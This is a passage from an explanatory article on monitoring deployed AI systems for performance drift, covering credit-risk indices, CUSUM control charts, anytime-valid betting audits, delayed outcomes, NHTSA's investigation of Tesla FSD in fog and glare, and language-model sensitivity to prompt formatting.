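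The index is convenient because it can be calculated without outcome data, but the fixed limits are of little use because they don't reflect how a shift affects defaults. If 2% of low-risk borrowers default, 5% of medium-risk ones and 15% of high-risk ones, the expected default rate among applicants in the example rises from 5.5% to 8.1%. If the shares had moved the other way, from 30/30/40 to 50/30/20, the index would also be 0.24, but expected defaults would have fallen.

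The limits also ignore the number of applicants. For small changes, ln(a/e) is close to (a − e)/e, so with n applicants

$$n\cdot\text{PSI}\approx n\sum_i\frac{(a_i-e_i)^2}{e_i}$$

The right-hand side is Pearson's chi-squared statistic, the standard measure of whether counts fit a set of expected shares. With three bands and no real change, it exceeds 5.99 in 5% of samples. The index is therefore statistically significant above about 5.99/n, which is 0.06 for 100 applicants and 0.0006 for 10,000. The shift in the table would be significant with only about 25 applicants. These figures assume that the bank knows the expected shares precisely, which is reasonable if it built the model on many more customers.

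For a small lender with ten equal bands and 50 applicants a month, the index averages about 0.2 when nothing has changed, and chance regularly pushes it past 0.25, causing a false alarm. A large lender may dismiss a real change because the index is low. If the shares move from 50/30/20 to 45/30/25, the index is only 0.016, but with 100,000 applicants that can't be chance. At the default rates above, it would mean 650 more defaults if the bank lent to all of them. A bank should ask separately whether a shift is larger than chance would produce and whether it is large enough to matter. The second question needs a limit set in money or defaults, not an index value such as 0.25.

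Like the unlabelled tests on retinal images, the index can't detect concept shift. In a recession, people with the same score may default twice as often while the share of people in each score band stays the same.

### Why testing every week misleads

Replacing the fixed limit with a proper significance test solves the problem of sample size but creates another. A test at the 5% level has a 95% chance of staying silent in a week without any change. If the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

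$$1-0.95^{52}\approx 0.93$$

Staff who have investigated several false alarms will probably take the next alarm less seriously. Running many tests at once makes false alarms more likely, as it did with the five tests on the retinal model's outputs. For hospitals that test many inputs or patient groups at once, Dolin and colleagues point to methods that limit the share of alarms that are false.

With the Bonferroni correction, the hospital would test each week at about the 0.1% level (5% divided by 52). But each test would use only one week's data and would miss any moderate decline, even one that would be obvious over ten weeks.

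Pooling all the data since launch and repeating the ordinary test as new cases come in also fails, because it raises too many false alarms. With 50 equally spaced looks at a growing dataset, a test at the 5% level gives a false alarm about a third of the time. The pooled result varies by chance, and each look is another opportunity to find it above the limit. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) notes that somebody who keeps looking forever is certain to get a false alarm eventually. A hospital needs a method that accumulates evidence over time and accounts for the number of looks.

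### The cumulative-sum control chart

Engineers developed control charts to detect when a factory process goes wrong. A control chart plots a number over time and raises an alarm when the number crosses a limit. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) propose in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* that hospitals use these charts to monitor AI models. The charts are meant to separate the ordinary variation of a stable process from variation that has a new cause, such as a changed treatment guideline.

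The cumulative-sum chart (CUSUM) adds up small deviations. Let x be the number of errors a model makes in a week and μ the normal number. The chart's value S starts at 0, and each week

$$S_t=\max\big(0,\;S_{t-1}+x_t-\mu-k\big)$$

The slack k stops the sum from rising steadily in normal weeks. It is usually half the increase the hospital wants to detect. The chart raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h.

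Suppose a warning model makes 100 predictions a week and normally gets about 10 of them wrong, with a standard deviation of 3. The hospital wants to detect a rise to 13 errors a week, so it sets k at 1.5 and h at 12, which is four standard deviations. The error rate rises from week 4.

| Week | Errors | Errors minus 11.5 | Chart value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
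| 3 | 10 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 14 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 13 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 15 | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| 7 | 12 | 0.5 | 8.0 |
| 8 | 14 | 2.5 | 10.5 |
| 9 | 15 | 3.5 | 14.0 (alarm) |

No single week in this series reached the 16 errors needed for significance at the 5% level. The chart raises an alarm because six slightly bad weeks in a row are unlikely to occur by chance.

A CUSUM chart will also give a false alarm eventually, but its designer can control how often. If the weekly numbers follow a normal distribution, these settings give a false alarm about every 335 weeks on average, or more than six years. The chart takes about eight weeks on average to detect a rise to 13. Raising h to 15 would reduce false alarms to about one in 18 years but lengthen the average delay to about ten weeks. A regulator could ask a manufacturer for the false alarm rate and the average delay, and can understand both without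 knowing the formula.

Feng and colleagues note that the standard version of the chart assumes a known mean and variance before the shift, as well as a chosen size of shift. If a hospital estimates the normal number of errors from a short period and gets 9 when it is really 10, the same settings will give a false alarm about once in 50 weeks instead of once in 335. A winter with more flu also changes both patients and errors, so Feng and colleagues suggest predicting the expected value for each season and charting the difference from it.

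They illustrate the method with a simulated model that forecasts a patient's blood pressure from their current blood pressure and heart rate. One new patient arrives at each time point. At time 30, the average starting blood pressure shifts slightly, and the relation between the inputs and the later blood pressure changes more strongly. Separate charts track the two inputs and the forecasting errors, each with a false alarm rate of 5%. The alarm comes at time 35, five patients after the change.

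A single simulation with a deliberately strong change shows how the method works but provides little evidence about typical detection delays in a hospital. In 2022, Feng and colleagues found very few evaluations of continuous monitoring on medical data, and most of those used simulations or one private dataset. Public hospital records are a poor substitute because hospitals often shift the dates at random to protect patients, which blurs the changes over time that a monitor should detect.

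A chart of errors also can't show why accuracy has fallen. The patients may have changed, or the disease may behave differently. Feng and colleagues therefore add charts of the inputs and a procedure that compares the original model with one refitted to recent data. If the refitted model fits clearly better, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. For a neural network, they suggest applying this procedure to a simple model that adjusts the network's scores.

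### Evidence that grows like a bettor's wealth

Another family of tests gives a stronger guarantee about false alarms. A hospital or regulator can check the results after every case and stop at any time, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level α. Zhou and colleagues describe these tests as betting.

Suppose a manufacturer claims that its model is right at least 90% of the time. A sceptic starts with €1 and bets on every case that the true figure is lower, say 80%. After each case, her wealth is multiplied by the probability of the result if she is right, divided by its probability if the model is exactly 90% accurate:

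- If the model's answer is correct, she multiplies her wealth by 0.80/0.90, or 0.89.
- If the answer is wrong, she multiplies it by 0.20/0.10, or 2.

If the model is 90% accurate, the game is fair, because the average multiplier is 0.9 × 0.89 + 0.1 × 2 ≈ 1. If the model is more accurate than that, she loses money on average, so she can expect to make money only if the claim is false.

In general, for a claimed accuracy q and a suspected shortfall δ, her wealth after t cases is

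$$E_t=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\frac{p(Y_k;\,q-\delta)}{p(Y_k;\,q)}$$

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the probability of that result at the stated accuracy. The alarm sounds when her wealth reaches 1/α, which is €20 for α = 5%.

The limit holds because the game is fair. Suppose she plans to stop as soon as she has €20. If she had more than a 5% chance of getting there, her average final wealth would exceed 0.05 × €20 = €1, the amount she started with, and nobody can expect to gain from a fair game. So her chance of ever reaching €20 is at most 5%, however often she looks.

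If the first answer is correct, the second wrong and the third correct, she has €0.89, then €1.78, then €1.58. If the model has made 7 errors after 28 cases, she has 2⁷ × (8/9)²¹, or about €10.80. If the 29th answer is wrong, her wealth doubles to €21.60 and the alarm sounds. A model with a true accuracy of 80% would set off the alarm after roughly 70 cases on average.

This simple bet can expose a model that was bad from the start, but it is slow to detect a good model's later decline because the sceptic will have lost almost all her money by then. After 1,000 cases at 90% accuracy, she typically has far less than a trillionth of a euro. If accuracy then fell to 80%, she would need about 900 more cases to reach €20. A CUSUM chart avoids this problem by resetting to zero when the evidence favours the model, but it no longer limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

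Zhou and colleagues compromise by having the bettor split her starting money into many small stakes and begin a new bet at each case, so that some money is still unspent when the model declines. If she stakes a thousandth of a euro on each of 1,000 starting points, the bet that begins at the moment of decline must grow by a factor of 20,000 instead of 20. That takes up to about 220 cases, far fewer than 900 but about three times as many as if she had known when to start. A bank or hospital that can tolerate an occasional false alarm will probably prefer a CUSUM chart for daily use. The betting test makes more sense where an alarm has serious consequences, such as a regulator suspending the product.

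### An audit that chooses its cases as it goes

Zhou and colleagues developed their method for a harder task than watching an average. An auditor who tests a generative AI system often has only 10 to 50 cases that experts can check by hand. She uses the first results to guess where the system is weak, then chooses the next cases there. This is a sensible way to find faults, but it makes ordinary statistical tests invalid because she uses the results so far to decide what to test next and when to stop.

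Their solution is to run two bets:

- **Against the system:** the claim is that every group making up at least a given share of cases (5% in the experiments) reaches a required score. If the auditor's wealth reaches 1/α, she has shown that a failing group exists.
- **Against the auditor:** the claim is that her search will settle on a failing group within a set budget of cases. If this bet reaches 1/α, the system has passed her audit.

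The bet against the auditor can't start until she has used up the budget. Zhou and colleagues prove that before then, no valid test is more likely to pass a sound system than a faulty one. A high-risk product needs a larger budget because rare faults take longer to find.

In one experiment, researchers took difficult science questions and simulated AI systems that did worse in chemistry, especially on advanced questions. They repeated each audit 100 times. An automated auditor that learned from each answer found the fault more often than auditors that followed a fixed plan. An auditor given the fault's location needed only 15 to 25 cases. No method reported a fault in a system without one.

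The auditors with fixed plans often passed the faulty systems because they rarely looked in the right place. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass shows a system is sound in every sufficiently large group only if the auditor is sure to find any fault given enough cases. A company could therefore hire a weak auditor and obtain a statistically correct pass for a bad product.

The other experiment used a real language-model system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. Human experts had checked 81 notes in 28 categories. The system agreed with them 88% of the time overall, above the 83% that Zhou and colleagues required, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. The automated auditor received no information about the categories, yet it concentrated on the weak ones and usually needed fewer cases than auditors with fixed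 plans.

No human auditors took part in these experiments, so it's unknown how well people would do with the same rules. The guarantee doesn't cover groups smaller than the chosen share. It also assumes that the system's quality on a given kind of case stays the same during the audit, so a pass is no evidence about the system after the company updates it.

### Outcomes that come late or never

Both the chart of errors and the betting test require knowing whether each prediction was right. A bank may wait a year or more to learn whether a borrower repays. A hospital that scores 50 patients a day for their risk of dying within 30 days will have scored 1,500 of them before the first complete result arrives. If the model fails on the first day, even a perfect test will detect the failure at least a month late.

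Feng and colleagues suggest monitoring an earlier outcome instead, such as survival to five days rather than 30. The hospital would then have scored only 250 patients before the first result. The earlier outcome can mislead if early and late deaths have different causes, but Feng and colleagues accept a weaker link between the two outcomes than a drug trial would require, because a false alarm here leads only to an investigation. Charts of the model's inputs give an even earlier warning, but they have the same limits as all tests that don't use outcome labels.

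Late outcomes also create a bias that is easy to overlook. Suppose 10 of 100 new borrowers will default within a year, five of them in the first three months. After three months, the bank knows the final result for only those five, because the others still have time to default. If it feeds results into a monitor as they arrive, all the results in the monitor at three months will be defaults. To avoid this bias, the bank has to wait until a whole group of borrowers has completed the year, or compare defaults at three months with the number it expected by then.

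Some outcomes are never observed, such as whether the people a bank rejected would have repaid. If the model begins to reject good applicants from a new group, the bank's default records will look excellent. The bank could detect the error only by lending to some applicants the model would reject and accepting the losses.

### When the treatment prevents the event

A model can look wrong when doctors act on its alert and prevent the event it predicted. Suppose a model predicts dangerous drops in blood pressure and flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would have had one without treatment. It misses another 20. Its true positive predictive value is 60%, and its true sensitivity is 60 out of 80, or 75%. Doctors treat the flagged patients and prevent 40 of the 60 episodes. The hospital's records then show 20 episodes among the flagged patients and 20 among the others, so the measured positive predictive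 value is 20% and the measured sensitivity is 50%.

If doctors learn to respond better and prevent 50 episodes, the apparent figures fall to 10% and 33%. A CUSUM chart would raise an alarm because care had improved. Feng and colleagues write that the more effective the AI, the faster its performance appears to decline. Retraining the model on these records could do damage, because the new model might learn to classify patients whom treatment had saved as not at risk.

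The bias can also go in the opposite direction, as in the sepsis study whose definition of sepsis included orders that an alert could prompt. A hospital needs to know the direction of the bias before it can correct for the effect of alerts.

The cleanest remedy is to withhold alerts from a random selection of patients and see what happens to them. In the example, measuring the positive predictive value of 60% to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take about 92 withheld alerts. As a result, about 37 patients would suffer an episode that treatment would have prevented. Few ethics committees would accept this for a model that doctors already trust. Withholding alerts is easier to justify before launch, when nobody knows whether they help. The silent run described for the sepsis model collects the same information at that stage, but its results become outdated as patients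 and treatments change.

The alternative is to estimate from existing records what would have happened without treatment. For this to work, the records usually have to contain everything that influenced both the doctor's decision and the patient's outcome. If doctors treat the patients who look worst, and nobody records how a patient looks, the estimate will be wrong. For continuous monitoring, the records have to meet this requirement all the time. Feng and colleagues concluded in 2022 that there was no definitive solution.

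### NIST on the state of monitoring

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked practitioners how they handle such problems. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4) draws on 87 papers and on three workshops in 2025 with more than 250 participants. The report concludes that people across the field agree monitoring is needed, but that best practices, validated methods and even common terms are still at an early stage.

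Several of the gaps concern basic parts of the methods above. Participants asked how to set a baseline for performance, how far results may move before somebody has to act, and how to tell that a model has become outdated. They lacked reliable correct answers to check outputs against, and knew of no agreed standard for choosing measures or tools. Some said it was unclear what to do once a monitor had found an anomaly. They also had no agreed answer on how often to monitor, and one asked whether "continuous" monitoring really means continuous. Participants also said that the field was not thinking enough about the feedback between people and AI systems.

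Rao and colleagues collected opinions and tested no monitoring methods, so their report isn't evidence that control charts or betting tests fail. The report is also mainly about generative AI, where monitoring may require judging free text and the same request can produce different answers. The properties of a CUSUM chart are well understood when it tracks a number such as weekly errors, but there is no proof yet that it works on deployed AI systems, where somebody must first decide what counts as an error.

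That decision can change the result. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The developer replied that a given score meant the same risk in both groups. They were analysing the same tool using different definitions of fairness. A monitoring plan has to set its measure, whether of fairness or of sepsis, before the data arrive.

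Access to data is another obstacle. Rao and colleagues report that the developer of a general-purpose model often doesn't know how customers use it unless the customers tell it, while the customers can't see inside the model. Privacy law and trade secrets limit what the two sides can share. In health care, Feng and colleagues expect hospitals to make local adjustments and vendors to handle larger updates that need data from many sites. They want an independent body to do the monitoring, because a vendor that monitors its own product has a conflict of interest.

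Without a validated standard to cite, a regulator could ask each company to show how its monitor performs on the company's own records. The company would replay a year of past predictions in their original order, with outcomes arriving as late as they did in reality, and count the false alarms. It would then add errors from a chosen date, enough to cause a decline of a size set by the regulator, and measure how many weeks pass before the alarm. Feng and colleagues would let the regulator suspend a product's licence if its performance declined at several hospitals at once.

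## Driver assistance in glare, fog and dust

A car that drives into fog has a few seconds to respond, while a hospital can take days to look into an alarm from a monitor. Since October 2024 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating whether Tesla's driver assistance system warns drivers early enough when its cameras can no longer see the road properly.

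Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system, now labelled "Supervised", steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road at all times and take over when necessary. It relies on cameras alone. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021 and then added software that is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. NHTSA calls this software the degradation detection system.

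Fog is a covariate shift because it changes the camera's images but not the position of the car ahead. The investigation mainly concerns whether FSD can detect such a shift.

### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes four Teslas that crashed with Full Self-Driving (FSD) engaged after entering an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.4 million vehicles on 17 October 2024.

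At that stage, NHTSA was looking at how well FSD worked in poor visibility in general. Its *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) defines the alleged defect as a failure to fully detect or respond appropriately to such conditions. The case mostly excludes ordinary rain and darkness, since wipers and headlights can deal with them.

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* describes as a required step before a possible recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA is also examining six more recent crashes that may be related. The alleged defect has narrowed to a failure to detect that visibility has degraded the system and to warn the driver appropriately. A system that drives badly in fog could therefore be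 free of this defect if it detected the fog early and told the driver.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view or gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla started work on an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

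Tesla's general defence, made to regulators and in court, is that it has repeatedly told drivers the system can't drive the car by itself (Ott, *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, 2026). According to NHTSA, Tesla also said in April 2025 that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. Even if this is true, the technique would probably do little for fog and dust, which scatter the light from distant objects before it reaches the camera.

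NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, makes 24 requests of Tesla. One concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The original deadline was 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended it to 23 September for eight requests, including those on crash details, tests and driver alerts. By early December, NHTSA did not appear to have announced a recall or any other decision. Tesla's answers may never be made fully public. Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's page were either fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

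### What counts as a warning in time

A car travelling at speed v, whose driver needs t seconds to react and then brakes with deceleration a, stops after a distance of

$$d=vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 108 km/h (30 metres per second), with a reaction time of 2.5 seconds and firm braking at 7 m/s², a car needs 75 + 64 = 139 metres to stop. If fog prevents the cameras from detecting a stopped car until it is 60 metres away, a warning at that moment is useless, because the collision will happen in two seconds, before the driver has touched the brake. The system therefore has to react to the fog, before it detects the stopped car. Slowing down early would also work, because at half the speed the car would stop within 54 metres.

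The car has to assess the few images its cameras have just taken, so it cannot use the methods that compare sets of retinal images, which need hundreds. It needs something closer to an outlier detector. If that detector learned from examples, it can fail on kinds of fog that its training data did not include. NHTSA has therefore asked Tesla how many cases of fog, glare and dust the training, validation and test data contained.

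Tesla can't easily make the warning more sensitive because dangerously poor visibility is rare, so even a low false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct warnings. Suppose a detector checks 10,000 stretches of road, 100 of which have dangerously poor visibility. It correctly warns about 90 of those, but also gives false alarms on 1% of the 9,900 clear stretches, or 99 in all, so fewer than half of its warnings are correct. If the manufacturer raises the threshold so that false alarms fall to 20 and correct warnings to 70, drivers will find the system much less annoying, but it will miss 30 dangerous stretches instead of 10.

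In its letter, NHTSA asks about this trade-off, requesting the numbers of correct warnings, false alarms and missed cases, the threshold, and any loss of detection caused by efforts to reduce unnecessary braking. NHTSA also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A less prominent alert may be reasonable if most alerts are false, but it will probably take longer to get the attention of a driver who is looking elsewhere.

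A driver can see fog without knowing how far it has reduced the range of the cameras, and low sun may blind a camera while a driver with a sun visor still sees fairly well. Both points weaken the best argument Tesla could make against calling the missing alert a defect, which is that a driver who is watching the road, as the manual requires, can see the fog without a warning. According to NHTSA, the circumstances of the nine crashes indicate that drivers may not have known that FSD had reached its limits, or that they had to prevent a collision themselves.

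Tesla's advertising also weakens the objection. NHTSA lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Musk replied to a post about FSD's trouble with fog, rain and direct sunlight by saying that FSD "can operate in all conditions". In an e-mail to Tesla, Topka (2025), who heads NHTSA's defects office, expressed concern that a new function would promote FSD to drowsy drivers. The 2.5-second reaction time in the calculation above is too short for a drowsy driver.

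### Turning conditions into a list

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which an automated driving function is meant to work, such as road type, weather, light and speed. A manufacturer can design the function to switch off outside those conditions. With FSD, the driver largely decides whether conditions are suitable. NHTSA wrote in 2024 that drivers in the first four crashes may not have known that they were responsible for selecting the ODD.

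"Reduced visibility" is too vague to test. A usable ODD gives each condition a measurable quantity and states what the car must do at each level. The limits in this example are invented, but the fog limits are consistent with the stopping distances above.

| Condition | Measured by | Drives normally | Warns, and slows to 54 km/h | Hands over to the driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog or dust | Distance at which the cameras detect a stopped car | Over 150 m | 60 to 150 m | Under 60 m |
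| Low sun | Overexposed share of the front camera's picture | Under 5% | 5 to 20% | Over 20% |
| Dirt on the lens | Blocked share of the picture | Under 5% | 5 to 20% | Over 20% |

A tester can now produce fog in which the test car's cameras detect a stopped car at 140 metres, and check whether the test car warns its driver and slows down. The test car also has to begin handing over control early enough for the driver to respond, so the tester would measure the timing of the handover separately.

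In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for much of the data such a table needs. Tesla must state the maximum distance at which FSD detects an object and the distance at which it can classify one, in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, along with measures such as the density of the fog. It must also say in which conditions FSD stays engaged, in which it hands over control and which it can't recognise at all. For handovers, NHTSA wants the times from when the obscured area comes into view until FSD detects it, issues an alert and disengages. If Tesla lacks any of these figures, it must supply comparable data or explain how it expects performance to change.

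The list can quickly become too long to test in full. Five kinds of weather, four kinds of light, four types of road and three speed ranges make 240 combinations, which would take 72,000 trials at 300 per combination. Testers have to decide which combinations are common or dangerous enough to have their own row.

### Why an average hides the problem

Imagine that fog makes up 1% of trips, and that a system fails on 10% of trips in fog and 0.01% of all others. Its overall failure rate is

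$$0.01\times10\%+0.99\times0.01\%\approx0.11\%$$

The system fails on about one in 900 trips nationally, but on one in ten trips in fog. Foggy trips account for 91% of all failures. In a valley where 20% of trips are foggy, the same system would fail on 2% of trips, 18 times the national average. An update that halved failures in clear weather would reduce the national failure rate by less than 5%.

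A random sample of trips can reveal that a system fails more often in fog if testers record the conditions. In 10,000 trips, they would expect about 100 in fog, with ten failures, and one failure in the other 9,900. If they recorded only the total, they would see 11 failures in 10,000 trips and have no reason to suspect fog.

Testing each condition separately raises the question of how many trials are enough. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

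$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 trials in fog without a failure, a manufacturer can claim only that the failure rate is below about 1%. The true rate could still be almost 100 times the rate in clear weather. To show that fog is as safe as clear weather in this example, with a rate of no more than 0.01%, the manufacturer would need 30,000 trials in fog without a failure, or 3 million trips if it waited for fog to occur on ordinary trips. A single failure in the 300 trials would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%.

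Finding a serious problem takes far fewer trials. If the true failure rate were 10%, the chance of 29 trials without a failure would be less than 5%. A regulator with a fog machine and a test track could therefore rule out a failure rate that high within days.

The trials have to be independent. Driving 300 times through the same artificial fog towards the same parked car mostly tests one situation, so testers would need to vary the fog's density, the light, the road and the obstacle. They could also add fog to recorded video, much as NIST drew masks on photographs, but that would not show how real glare affects a lens. For the defect that NHTSA alleges, a trial should count as a failure if the warning comes too late, even if the car happens to stop.

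### A probabilistic model of the conditions

To turn the failure rates for each condition into an overall rate, testers need to know how often each condition occurs. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, a technical report from the Berlin company ITPower Solutions, Wiesbrock (2026) proposes including these frequencies in the ODD.

In his opening example, a classifier of cats and dogs scores 94% on one tester's pictures, mostly of cats, and 86% on another's, mostly of dogs. Its accuracy is 90.7% when weighted by the ratio of cats to dogs in Germany.

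An ODD for a train or a car has far more than two kinds of case. Engineers often describe it with an ontology, a structured list of everything that can occur there (weather, signals, obstacles), their features and the relations between them. Wiesbrock adds probabilities to the ontology. The engineer states how common each feature is on its own and uses a function to describe how features depend on each other, for example that summer is warmer than winter. Algorithms then calculate the probability of each combination, which is meant to save engineers from entering and maintaining a huge table of conditional probabilities by hand.

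Dependencies between driving conditions can greatly change how often they occur together. If 1% of driving takes place in fog and 5% at dawn, a model that treats the two as independent would estimate that 0.05% of driving takes place in fog at dawn. But if half of all driving in fog happens at dawn, the true share is 0.5%, ten times as much. A test set based on the lower estimate would contain far too few of these cases.

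Testers can use the finished model to draw test cases in realistic proportions and calculate how many they need to support a promised level of accuracy. They can also reweight the results of earlier tests and check whether training data are balanced. Wiesbrock demonstrates the modelling on automatic trains that must detect obstacles on the track. The example shows how to build such a model, but it does not show that the method would have predicted failures on real journeys.

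A strictly representative test set is also inefficient for rare dangers. If fog makes up 1% of cases, testers need 30,000 cases to get 300 in fog. It would be cheaper to test fog far more often than it occurs, and then weight the results:

$$r=\sum_g w_g\,r_g$$

Here r_g is the failure rate in condition g, and w_g is the share of driving in that condition. The model would supply the weights, but they can change because drivers may use FSD more often in fog once they hear that it works in all conditions. A regulator should also set a maximum for each r_g, because a limit on r alone would let a manufacturer offset dangerous performance in fog with excellent performance on sunny days.

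### Investigating crashes or testing before sale

US manufacturers certify their own vehicles. When Tesla began commercial service on 3 September 2026 with the Cybercab, a car without pedals or a steering wheel, it told NHTSA that it had certified the vehicles itself. NHTSA opened an examination of the technical basis for that certification the same day (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). For driver assistance, NHTSA relies heavily on a 2021 order requiring manufacturers to report certain crashes. The FSD case began with four such reports.

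Crash reports can reveal dangers that nobody thought to test for, including those that arise from how real drivers rely on a system. But they arrive after someone may have been hurt, and sometimes very late. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) explains that the agency opened an audit of Tesla that year because many crash reports were submitted several months or more after the crashes. In the FSD case, Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting.

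The reports also don't contain a failure rate. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports a record 236 crashes with Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) adds three further fatal crashes. Both counts include Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system. The number of active FSD customers rose from 1.04 million to 1.74 million in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (Teslarati, 2026). Crashes can be expected to rise with use, even if the risk per mile stays the same. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode and model, but not by visibility, so this mileage alone won't give a crash rate for fog.

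Drivers taking over in time would provide much more data than crashes. Until November 2026, Tesla's Full Self-Driving showed drivers a menu after they took over, with the choices "Parking", "Navigation", "Critical" and "Other". Teslarati's *Tesla removed the most annoying part of Full Self-Driving* (2026) reports that many owners pressed "Critical" every time to dismiss the menu, and that version 15 no longer has it. A regulator could instead require the car to record each takeover automatically, together with the visibility at the time.

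If NHTSA finds a defect, the usual remedy is a recall, which for software can be an update sent to the cars. An update is quick to install but may not fix the defect. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, updated its whole fleet in November 2025 because its cars were passing stopped school buses. NHTSA later opened an investigation into the update because most of the known incidents had happened after it, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026). For FSD, NHTSA could require a new version to pass tests in fog, glare and dust before accepting a recall as complete.

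In Europe, an authority must approve a vehicle type or system before it is sold, often under rules agreed at the United Nations. UN Regulation No. 171 covers systems that help steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes* reports that the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, was reviewing FSD. By 3 December 2026, at least twelve EU countries allowed it, according to Teslarati, a website for Tesla enthusiasts. EU-wide approval requires votes from 15 member states with 65% of the population. These approvals do not settle the American case, because the authorities may have tested FSD in other conditions or tested another version of the software.

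Testing before sale could have found a 10% failure rate in fog without anyone crashing, if fog was among the test conditions. It is much less suited to finding out how drivers behave after months of uneventful trips, when they may have stopped paying close attention. It also can't cover software that doesn't exist yet. FSD was at version 13 in December 2024, two months into NHTSA's investigation, and version 15 came out in November 2026. An approval authority would have to repeat its tests after each major update and add a test condition whenever a crash report reveals one it had missed.

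## Language models under changes of wording, language and conversation

A language model is a program that continues a text. Its input, called the prompt, can contain a question, instructions from the company that runs the service, documents and the whole conversation so far. Any of these can change while the task stays the same, and such changes happen every day. For example, one customer may ask for a refund in a single careful sentence, another in three hurried messages full of typing errors, and a third in Malay.

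The tests on retinal images compared new data with reference data, but both are usually missing for language models. Outsiders rarely know what a developer used for training, and nobody can list in advance what people will type. Mukundan and colleagues point out that defining a probability distribution over all possible inputs doesn't show that future conversations will follow it, because a user's next message depends partly on the model's last reply. Researchers therefore keep the task fixed, vary one feature of the prompt and measure how much the score changes, much as NIST did with its drawn masks.

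### Punctuation, spacing and capital letters

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only details that most readers would ignore, such as the punctuation after a heading, capital letters, line breaks, or whether the answer options had letters or Roman numerals. They gave each model one or five solved examples followed by a new question. The test covered 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with ten randomly chosen formats for each. For formats p and a set of questions D, they defined the spread as the gap between the best and the worst accuracy m:

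$$\text{spread}=\max_i m(p_i,D)-\min_i m(p_i,D)$$

The median spread in accuracy across formats was 7.5 percentage points. In the most extreme case, the accuracy of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B differed by 76 points between two formats. Larger models, more solved examples and extra training to follow instructions did not remove the problem.

Format could also decide which of two models looked better. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the much larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that it trailed by at least two points in another. In three quarters of these reversals, both results were statistically significant. A buyer who tested only one format could therefore have picked the wrong model on evidence that looked solid.

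Rewording the instructions had similar effects on models of that generation. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9% with its worst prompt, 45 points below its best.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from the scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity comes from how researchers score the answers. A common method for multiple-choice questions checks which listed option the model assigns the highest probability as the next piece of text, rather than checking a written reply. Sclar and colleagues used this method for most of their results. Other scoring software searches the reply for an exact phrase and marks a correct answer wrong if the model words it differently.

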